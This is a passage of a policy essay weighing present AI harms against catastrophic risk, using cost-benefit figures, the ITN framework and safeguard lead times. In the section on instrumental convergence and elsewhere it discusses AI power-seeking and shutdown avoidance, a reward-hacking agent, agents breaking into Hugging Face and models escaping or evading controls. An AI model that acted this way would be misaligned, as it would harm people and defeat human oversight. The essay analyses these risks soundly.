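Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may depend on rejecting person-affecting views. They think work on AI avoids this problem, because some AI catastrophes would leave a large population, such as people living permanently under a dictator who controls the most powerful AI. Improving those lives benefits people who will exist either way. But many policies also change *which* people exist, so under the strictest person-affecting views even that isn't an improvement. It is also hard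 to explain under these views why climate change is bad for people who aren't yet born, which is a good reason to doubt them.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) argue instead, in *The Point of View of the Universe*, that someone who leans toward a person-affecting view could still be wrong, and so should give possible people some weight, perhaps 10 percent of what an existing person gets. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, AI work would then save the equivalent of 10 lives per $100, still far more than bednets. But the same weighting would put AI work behind bednets in the example based on Thorstad's objections, where the background risk was 20 percent, the AI risk was 0.1 percent, and $100 saved 0.05 lives before the weighting.

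### The argument from people alive now

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that governments shouldn't rely on the idea that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Many voters don't accept this idea, and taken literally, it would justify extreme taxes on people today for minute reductions in risk. The paper argues that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

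"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It relies mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. On these estimates, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

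They propose a set of programs that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Lives.** The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying if a catastrophe happens. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points saves 0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million American lives, which they round down to 181,500.
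2. **Value per life.** If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this the *value of a statistical life*. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range that started at about $7 million.
3. **Total.** 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion.
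4. **Discounting.** If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts at 7 percent, the total is worth $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10, or $646 billion.

That is well above $400 billion, even though nearly every input was conservative. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 percent of the years of life would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programs pass the test even counting only the $517 billion benefit to them.

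The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Only Americans alive today count | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| Value of a statistical life is $11.8 million | $1.09 trillion | 2.7 |
| Discount rate is 3% | $945 billion | 2.4 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | 8.1 |
| Risk falls by 0.05 points | $323 billion | 0.8 |
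| Risk falls by 0.01 points | $65 billion | 0.2 |
| Only California's 39 million people count | $76 billion | 0.2 |

Shulman and Thornley's best estimate of the reduction in risk is 0.5 percentage points. Combined with the higher value of life and the lower discount rate, that estimate gives a benefit of about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The assumed reduction in risk can change the result by a factor of 50, compared with about two for the official values and discount rates, and it has the least evidence behind it of any input. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that match everything people now know, and find it plausible that the programs would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. They acknowledge that they don't have room to defend this fully. The programs break even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage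 points, so the margin for error is fairly small unless the other inputs are more favorable.

The argument for the pandemic programs has better support, and it doesn't depend on forecasts of an unprecedented disaster. The Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another one by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than these programs would cost. About one pandemic that bad happens each century, so that reduction means preventing one in five.

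California's row shows why a single state might reasonably do less than the country. The state would pay the whole cost and receive about an eighth of the American benefit. The United States has the same problem on a larger scale, since most of the people it would save live in other countries. Shulman and Thornley note that a program too expensive for one country can be worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

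Passing a cost-benefit test also shows only that a program is better than not spending the money, not that it should come first. Healy and Malhotra estimated that ordinary disaster preparedness saved about $15 per dollar spent, which is more than the conservative estimate here and roughly equal to the optimistic one. By this argument, a government should probably spend more on reducing both kinds of risk.

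### Obligations to people now

Neither argument covers what governments owe to particular people. Greaves and MacAskill separate the claim that protecting the far future does the most good from the claim that people ought to protect it. They connect the two by arguing that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the choice doesn't require violating anyone's rights.

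Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* examines whether high stakes create a duty to people who don't yet exist and whose identities depend on the choice. People can hardly complain about a policy if they would never have been born without it, so there may be no such duty. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies that good people want to act well, not merely to avoid breaking their duties. Someone can therefore have a decisive reason to protect the future even if not doing so would wrong no one.

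Karri Heikkinen points out that putting existential risk first conflicts with views on which many small benefits can't outweigh one person's much stronger claim. Money spent on a bednet might save a child from a serious risk of death. The same money spent on AI safety would improve each future person's prospects by only a minute amount, so on these views the child's claim takes priority however many future people there are. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such views would also excuse people from voting or from fighting in the Second World War, where each person's contribution makes only a tiny difference to everyone else. They concede that voters and soldiers don't usually give up a chance to save many identified people, so the cases may not be comparable. Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do better to argue against these views than to try to accommodate them.

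The objection also applies to Shulman and Thornley, because their programs lower each American's risk of death by only about 1 in 1,800 over a decade. But rules on clean air and car safety also reduce each person's risk by a small amount. Anyone who rejects the catastrophe programs for this reason has to explain why it doesn't count against those rules too.

Duties to people whom a government has wronged are harder to fit into either calculation. The police who arrested Robert Williams because of a faulty facial recognition match owe him something they don't owe strangers, even if the money would save more lives elsewhere. Thorstad mentions such duties as one way to resist longtermism, and they also limit ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They don't cover all present harms, though. A state that has done nothing to a teenager who uses a chatbot may still have good reason to protect her, but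 it has the same reason to protect her from a pandemic.

### Doubts about an AI catastrophe

AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. He multiplies a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20 percent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges one of the main reasons for taking the 20 percent estimate seriously.

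That reason is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power.
- Many will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

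The first claim doesn't imply the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems care so little about anything besides their goals that they would accept the ruin of humanity to achieve them.

One reason to expect such systems is that training often goes wrong. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent when it could see no dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Thorstad replies that these examples involve simple systems, while language models understand what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

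Another reason comes from theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down or enter a room with three other outcomes, and it values all four outcomes differently. If those values are assigned at random, the agent's favorite outcome is in the room three times out of four, so most possible agents avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that training doesn't produce values at random. Someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her has three bad options and one good one, but that doesn't make them likely to choose a bad one. He adds that wanting to stay switched on is far from wanting to disempower humanity.

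The point about random values is convincing, but GPT-4o's answers are weak evidence, because a model can answer ethical questions well and behave differently when it has a task and tools. Thorstad's paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in showed that capable models can do serious harm in pursuit of a narrow task, but it didn't show that models that seek some power would go on to seek control over humanity, which is the step Thorstad finds missing.

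He also shows only that leading arguments don't establish the danger, not that the danger is small. He thinks the argument for AI risk should be strong enough to justify the political attention it now gets. Under Price's rule of risk management, however, a large enough potential loss deserves a serious look well before anyone can prove that it is likely.

The table below shows how a lower probability affects both arguments. The middle column uses Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population and their assumption that $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk. The last column uses Shulman and Thornley's conservative inputs to show how much of a decade's AI risk the $10 billion they allow for AI over that decade must remove to pay for itself.

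| Risk of AI catastrophe this century | Future people: lives saved per $100 | People alive now: share of AI risk that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 10 | More than all of it |

The present-generation argument weakens as the estimated risk falls, as most people would want it to. At Ord's estimate of 10 percent, spending $10 billion on AI safety research is a bargain. At 0.1 percent, the research has to be very effective to be worth that much, and at 0.01 percent it isn't worth it even if it works perfectly. These figures spread the risk evenly over the century, so they would change if AI progress concentrated it in the next few years. Cheaper measures can be worth their cost at lower probabilities. California's disclosure law, for example, costs the public far less than $10 billion.

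The argument from future people still favors AI work over bednets in every row. A longtermist may see that as a strength, but it also means that evidence about AI has little effect on the conclusion, which is the worry about fanaticism. The middle column also makes the argument look stronger than it is. If nobody can explain how an AI system would come to seek that much power, there is little basis for saying that $1 billion would remove 1 percent of the danger.

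### Which objections apply to both arguments

| Objection | Future people | People alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier lives count for more | Defeats it | Little effect over ten years |
| High risk continues in later centuries | Shrinks it enormously | No effect |
| Nobody can predict very long-run effects | Serious | No effect |
| Tiny probabilities shouldn't decide | Serious for small donors, less so for governments | No effect |
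| Possible people have no claims | Serious for extinction, less so for other AI catastrophes | No effect |
| Governments have duties to people they have wronged | Limits it | Limits it |
| An AI catastrophe is very unlikely | Weakens it | Can defeat the AI part |
| Nobody knows how well the programs work | Serious | Serious |

A legislator who completely rejects longtermism therefore still has a good case for spending more on preventing catastrophes. But this case doesn't give extinction a special status. By its reasoning, a disaster that killed everyone would be 1.8 times as bad as one that killed 5 billion people. Most participants in Schubert and colleagues' experiment seemed to view Parfit's example this way.

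Shulman and Thornley claim that, in practice, a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one. Both governments would fund the best programs first, and each program leaves less risk for the next to remove. For example, suppose a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10 percent probability of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 percent probability of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. A program that halves the probability of spread removes half a percentage point of risk. A second program that halves the other probability then removes only a quarter of a point.

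They give no overall estimate to support "almost as much", and the claim is least convincing for expensive measures. A slowdown in AI development that cost Americans $1 trillion would have to lower the decade's risk by about 0.15 percentage points to pass their conservative test. A longtermist would accept the slowdown for a much smaller reduction in risk. If only such a slowdown would work, as the sponsors of the three state laws came close to saying in September 2026, their policy and the longtermist one differ a great deal.

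Longtermism and ordinary cost-benefit analysis also differ on shelters in which a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Such shelters fail a cost-benefit test because they would save hardly anyone alive today, but they could save the whole human future. Shulman and Thornley propose counting what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of later generations. If Americans would each pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on shelters. They argue that longtermists who want more than that should persuade their fellow citizens instead of asking governments to go beyond what those citizens would accept.

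## How to divide limited effort between present and future AI risks

Shulman and Thornley evaluated programs that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Most people who work on AI policy allocate much smaller amounts, such as a month of a staff member's time or a foundation's next grant. For them, the severity of each problem matters less than how much good one more hour or dollar would do. The worse problem may already have thousands of people working on it, or nobody may know how to make progress on it.

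### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky developed a framework for such comparisons around 2013, at the research group that became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a more precise form in 2014, which EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets out as three ratios:

- **Importance:** good done / share of the problem solved
- **Tractability:** share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
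- **Neglectedness:** percentage increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra person or dollar, because the other terms cancel. An extra $1 million doubles the budget of a field that spends $1 million, but adds only 0.001 percent to the budget of one that spends $100 billion.

Neglect alone isn't a reason to work on a problem. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, aging causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes study how to prevent aging. But many scientists think prevention is extremely hard, which is partly why so few people try.

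80,000 Hours admits several faults in the framework. People can make a problem score higher by defining it narrowly, so "malaria" scores higher than "global health". Comparing AI-designed pandemics with all of AI's present harms therefore favors the pandemics from the start. Neglect also counts in a problem's favor only if other people have bad reasons for ignoring it. And people who use the framework casually can count neglect three times, once directly, once because a neglected problem stays large, and once because its easiest work is still undone.

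*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the same framework, objects that the middle terms are unnecessary if they cancel. This objection is weak because people split up the calculation to estimate separately what they couldn't estimate together. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* argues that many critiques apply only to the informal version.

The essay's framework works best when each extra dollar does a little less good than the one before. But for some problems, such as eradicating a disease, most of the benefit comes only when the work is finished. The essay calls these "clustered value problems". Passing a bill is one of them, since a bill protects nobody until it becomes law.

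### A committee with two bills

Suppose a legislative committee has 450 staff hours to split between two bills, one on chatbots that harm children and one on frontier models that escape control. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method. "Value" is in arbitrary units and already allows for the chance that no model ever escapes.

| | Chatbot bill | Frontier-model bill |
|---|---|---|
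| Value of solving the whole problem | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share solved by doubling staff time | 10% | 1% |
| Hours already assigned | 400 | 50 |
| Value of the next hour | 0.025 | 0.2 |

The last row for the chatbot bill is 100 × 10% × 1/400. The frontier problem is ten times as large and ten times as hard, so importance and tractability cancel out. The next hour is worth eight times as much on the frontier bill only because that bill has an eighth as many hours.

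This doesn't mean the committee should move all its staff to the frontier bill. If every doubling of staff time solves the same share of a problem, each added hour does less good than the one before, and an extra hour does equal good on either bill once each has 225 hours. If doubling the time on the frontier bill would solve only 0.1 percent of the problem, the best split is about 41 hours for that bill and 409 for the other, close to the current split.

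The result therefore depends heavily on tractability, which is also the hardest ratio to estimate. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that problems can easily differ 300-fold in size, but that a claim that one is 100 times as tractable as another needs a special reason. If each doubling of effort solves 1 percent of a problem, solving all of it takes 100 doublings, or about 10^30 times the present effort. For the frontier bill, this means that one state committee can't solve the problem alone.

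Now suppose each bill needs 300 hours of analysis and negotiation before it can pass. If the committee splits its 450 hours evenly, both bills fail. It does better to finish one and spend the remaining 150 hours on the other, as a head start on the next session. If both bills will pass eventually, the committee only has to decide which one would be worse to delay by a year.

### When the nearest problem should come first

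Suppose the chatbot law would prevent 6 units of harm in every year it is in force, and the frontier law would prevent 100 units, but only if it is in force when a model escapes. Delaying the chatbot bill by a year would allow 6 units of harm. Delaying the frontier bill by a year would allow an expected harm of 100 units times the probability that a model escapes during that year. If that probability is 10 percent, for example, the expected harm is 10 units. The frontier bill should therefore go first if the probability is above 6 percent, and the chatbot bill if it is below.

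A legislator can therefore address a smaller danger before a very large one if the large one is unlikely to arrive in the meantime. This isn't short-sighted, and it doesn't require valuing future people less.

The reasoning fails if the committee never takes up the frontier bill. Next year there will be another urgent bill, and the committee will put off the frontier bill again for the same reason, just as the homeowner put off fixing her drain every year. A committee can guard against this if, before the session starts, it reserves some staff time for the later danger.

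Delay can also make the work easier or harder. Illinois found it easier to require audits after California had made developers write safety frameworks. But AI companies may be richer and better at lobbying by the time legislators act.

### The latest safe starting date

A safeguard that takes *T* years to build, started in year *s*, works from year *s* + *T*. To be ready for a danger that arrives in year *A*, it has to satisfy *s* + *T* ≤ *A*, so the latest safe starting date is

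*s* = *A* − *T*

or the expected arrival minus the lead time. Past cases give some idea of lead times. About two years passed between Wiener's first frontier-model bill and the day SB 53 took effect. Governments built the International Atomic Energy Agency in four, as *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* points out, a 2026 post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after chemists first warned about the ozone layer.

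Arrival dates are much harder to agree on. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus forecast the first general AI system for October 2032. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median date was 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100.

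| Forecast | Date | Latest start, 2-year safeguard | 4-year safeguard | 13-year safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | End of 2028 | End of 2026 | End of 2024 | 2015 |
| Metaculus | October 2032 | October 2030 | October 2028 | 2019 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | 2048 | 2046 | 2037 |

If Clark's forecast is right, it is already too late to start anything that takes as long as the atomic agency did, whereas a government could wait 20 years if the institute's is right. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario for a safer path that depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029. If that agreement takes four years, negotiations should have begun in 2025.

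These dates are for three different milestones, none of which is a catastrophe. An AI system could build its successor under good supervision and harm nobody. A weaker system could help someone make a biological weapon long before AI outperforms most professionals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had not reached the institute's milestone. So *A* in the formula could be earlier than any of these dates, or much later, or the danger might never arrive.

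A median is also the wrong date to plan by, because it leaves a 50 percent chance of being too late. The institute's experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of their panel would agree that such AI exists before 2100. Together with the 2050 median, that implies roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. If the yearly chance is constant, it is about 2.1 percent, and the cumulative chance reaches 10 percent in 2031. To keep the chance of being late to no more than 10 percent, a government would then have to start a four-year safeguard in 2027, even on the slowest forecast in the table. The constant yearly chance is an assumption, and people who expect slow progress would probably put less of the risk in the early years. Even so, someone can think advanced AI is probably decades away and still have good reason to start preparing now.

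### What short timelines do to the word "distant"

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues for dealing with urgent harms first because general intelligence seems remote, which leaves "plenty of time" to work out how to control it. This reasoning is sound if general intelligence is in fact remote. As evidence that it is, the article cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also says there was no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician.

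That last claim is out of date. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make that rating, so it may be too high. An independent test by Kirgis and colleagues in July was less flattering. AI agents did all the engineering needed to investigate two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Even so, agents that can do the engineering are well past the level that Brookings described. (Meta is a donor to Brookings, which says that donations don't influence its findings.)

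If Clark is right, his milestone will arrive during the term of the governor Californians elected in November 2026. That makes it *soon*, one of the four properties of nearness. Loss of control may still be unlikely, unprecedented and without identifiable victims, but those are different reasons for giving it less attention. A legislator who calls it "distant" should be able to say which reason they mean, because a new forecast of AI progress should change their mind if they mean it is far off, but may not if they mean it is unlikely.

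Short timelines also strengthen the argument based on people alive now, since even Nordhaus's discount rate reduces the weight of harms in 2032 by only about a quarter. But short timelines can make work less useful. If a danger is two years away and the only effective safeguard takes ten years, starting on it now won't help in time. The effort should then go to faster measures, such as emergency powers or response plans, or to near problems that people can still reduce.

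### Acting on thin evidence

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the same evidence dilemma as Ziosi and colleagues, in which policymakers risk either entrenching measures that don't work or waiting too long for proof.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security thinks waiting is the bigger mistake. In Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), he gives three reasons: AI develops faster than governments make policy, nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do, and models spread quickly once they exist. Senator Mitt Romney, who had proposed federal oversight of frontier models, told Roll Call that Congress moves "as slow as molasses". Two and a half years later, Congress hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law.

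There are also serious arguments against early rules. A rule based on a mistaken picture of the danger can cost a lot and protect nobody, and companies and regulators that have built their work around it may resist changing it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, takes the possibility of superintelligence fairly seriously but prefers light regulation, because he expects the federal government to be incompetent and self-serving. One reader of Segerie's post objected that laws about hypothetical problems almost always miss the real ones and turn industry and voters against the lawmakers.

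Segerie thinks the disagreement with Ball is about the probability of an AI takeover. He is right that the harm from a bad rule hardly matters if that probability is close to 50 percent, but few people outside his field would accept an estimate near that. At 1 percent, the harm matters a great deal, and so does whether legislators can reverse the rule.

Colorado's discrimination law suggests that an early rule doesn't always become entrenched. Legislators postponed it and then replaced much of it before it took effect. But the companies that would have had to comply wanted the change. A bad rule that suits the largest companies, for example by keeping out smaller competitors, could last much longer.

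The latest safe starting date helps with this dilemma by showing how long a government can usefully wait for evidence. If a safeguard takes four years to build and the danger may arrive in ten, the government can gather evidence for up to six years before it has to start building. Rules that impose little burden and are easy for legislators to reverse, such as disclosure requirements, make sense well before that date, while more burdensome ones, such as a cap on AI research, make sense only once the evidence is stronger or the date is closer.

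IBM opposed licensing for advanced models and wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause. This would spare governments from choosing between present and future risks, because liability doesn't require them to predict which harms will occur. It works well for fraud or discrimination, but poorly for catastrophes, because courts can award damages only after the harm and no company could pay for damage on that scale.

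### Measures that serve both aims

A legislature could avoid some of these trade-offs by choosing measures that help with both present harms and later catastrophes. The measures usually proposed are incident reporting, whistleblower protection and audits. Segerie adds that such measures produce evidence as well as preventing harm. Governments that receive incident reports and test results are more likely to notice when existing safeguards stop working, which makes the evidence dilemma less severe.

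The overlap between work on present and future AI risks depends on the details. In incident reporting, for example, a health department studying whether chatbots make teenagers more suicidal needs statistics from millions of conversations, and can wait months for them. An emergency office checking whether a model has escaped needs a detailed report of a single event within hours, even if nobody was hurt. One law can require both kinds of report, but a single form and deadline would serve one of the two agencies badly.

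**Whistleblower protection** works only when someone knows about the problem. An engineer at a frontier developer may see that a model is evading its controls. But the harm from a biased hiring program happens at thousands of other companies, whose staff may not know how the program works. A law that protects only people who report catastrophic dangers also doesn't protect an engineer who finds that a chatbot flirts with children.

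Audits for discrimination and for loss of control can share a licensing system, but the audit agency must still divide its auditors' hours between them. Tests also go out of date. A reader of Segerie's post worried that many current methods would fail for systems that keep learning after release, because a model that passed a test in January might be quite different by June.

Some measures reduce one kind of risk but increase the other. IBM told Roll Call that it favored open-source AI because a large community of outside developers can find dangers that a single company misses. This helps with finding bias or security flaws. But once a developer publishes a model that can help build a weapon, nobody can recall it.

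### Present harms that raise existential risk

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that the two aims also overlap because today's AI can make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one itself. They use Toby Ord's term *risk factor* for anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival directly but could lead countries to build or use more dangerous weapons.

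They describe several routes by which AI could act as a risk factor:

- **Between states:** if governments believe they are in an AI race, they may cut corners on safety, build autonomous weapons and stop cooperating on other dangers. The belief alone can do this, even if nobody is really ahead.
- **Between states and companies:** large technology firms can resist regulation. When Australia proposed making platforms pay for news in 2021, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.
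- **Between states and citizens:** facial recognition and predictive policing give governments more knowledge of, and power over, the people they rule.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar process, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, coordination fails, and existential threats go unanswered. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They acknowledge that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

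A chain like this becomes less likely with each added step. If each of the three steps has a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, violations lead to the final outcome one time in eight. Arguments about AI takeover also have several steps, so this isn't a reason to dismiss only one of the two arguments.

How to divide effort depends on how much a particular law would change the outcome. Suppose a breakdown in international cooperation would raise this century's existential risk from 10 to 12 percent, and a law against mass surveillance would lower the chance of a breakdown by 1 in 1,000. The law would then cut existential risk by 0.002 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's programs cost up to $400 billion to reduce risk by 0.1 points, so the law would be worth about $8 billion by that standard. But the 2 percentage points and the 1 in 1,000 are invented, and nobody has measured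 either. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their argument as a hypothesis and leave out the ways AI might reduce existential risk.

The argument also covers only some present harms. A law on surveillance, election manipulation or autonomous weapons could plausibly protect the institutions that would have to handle a catastrophe. It is much harder to see how a law on chatbots and children would protect them, though such a law can be justified without appealing to existential risk.

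### Whether political will is the bottleneck

People who work on catastrophic risk still have to choose between studying it and persuading others to act. Segerie argues that the field does too much research and too little persuasion. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. Companies fail to apply known safety practices, and governments still don't require DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

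Segerie says that he has an interest in this conclusion, because his think tank does the kind of work he wants people to fund. He tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

One of Segerie's main figures is that American AI governance has roughly 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. By the framework above, one more advocate enlarges the pool of advocates by 1.8 percent, while one more researcher enlarges the pool of researchers by 0.5 percent. If doubling either group did the same amount of good, the extra advocate would do 3.6 times as much good as the extra researcher. But people disagree about whether it would. Segerie cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods of persuasion known, changed attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that advocates need to repeat themselves, but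 the result could also mean that advocacy is less tractable than he hopes.

His evidence that the field already knows enough is mixed. SaferAI rates companies' risk management, and its highest score so far is Anthropic's 35 percent. A company that adopted every good practice found in the industry would get 59 percent. This supports his view that companies could do much better with what they know, but even that company would miss 41 points that no current practice would earn.

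Readers challenged other figures. Segerie had reported that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI mentioned "takeover". A reader had Claude check every submission and found that 108 (7 percent) raised loss of control or a similar concern. Segerie accepted that his keyword search was too narrow, but replied that only about nine submissions discussed the risk as existential. He had also cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, that strong international cooperation would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45 percent to 7 percent. Greenblatt replied that he now expected a smaller reduction, and Segerie changed the 7 percent to 19 percent. That is still a large drop, but both the 45 and the 19 percent are one person's judgment.

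A professional advocate who mostly agreed with Segerie argued that some research makes advocacy more effective, and described a Social Change Lab trial that tested how eleven AI harms affected about 3,500 people's willingness to act. Participants raised job loss first when asked, but it was among the least effective harms at motivating them to act. An advocate who had relied on job loss would want to know this before repeating the message many times. However, participants in the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues chose messages about jobs as some of the most motivating. Extinction resonated least in both studies. Yet in the trial, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, which is some evidence that concern about one danger can carry over to another.

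Segerie also doubts that an incident will replace advocacy. In his experience, officials who heard about Claude Mythos worried only about hacking or asked whether it was just hype. He thinks a crisis leads to good rules only where people have prepared for it. He wrote this shortly before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and California's response fits his view fairly well. Newsom ordered new proposals within two months of the news, and Wiener had by then been campaigning in the state for more than two years. But the state could also draw on a report by its own experts and ideas from a vetoed bill, so the case doesn't show that persuasion was scarcer than research.
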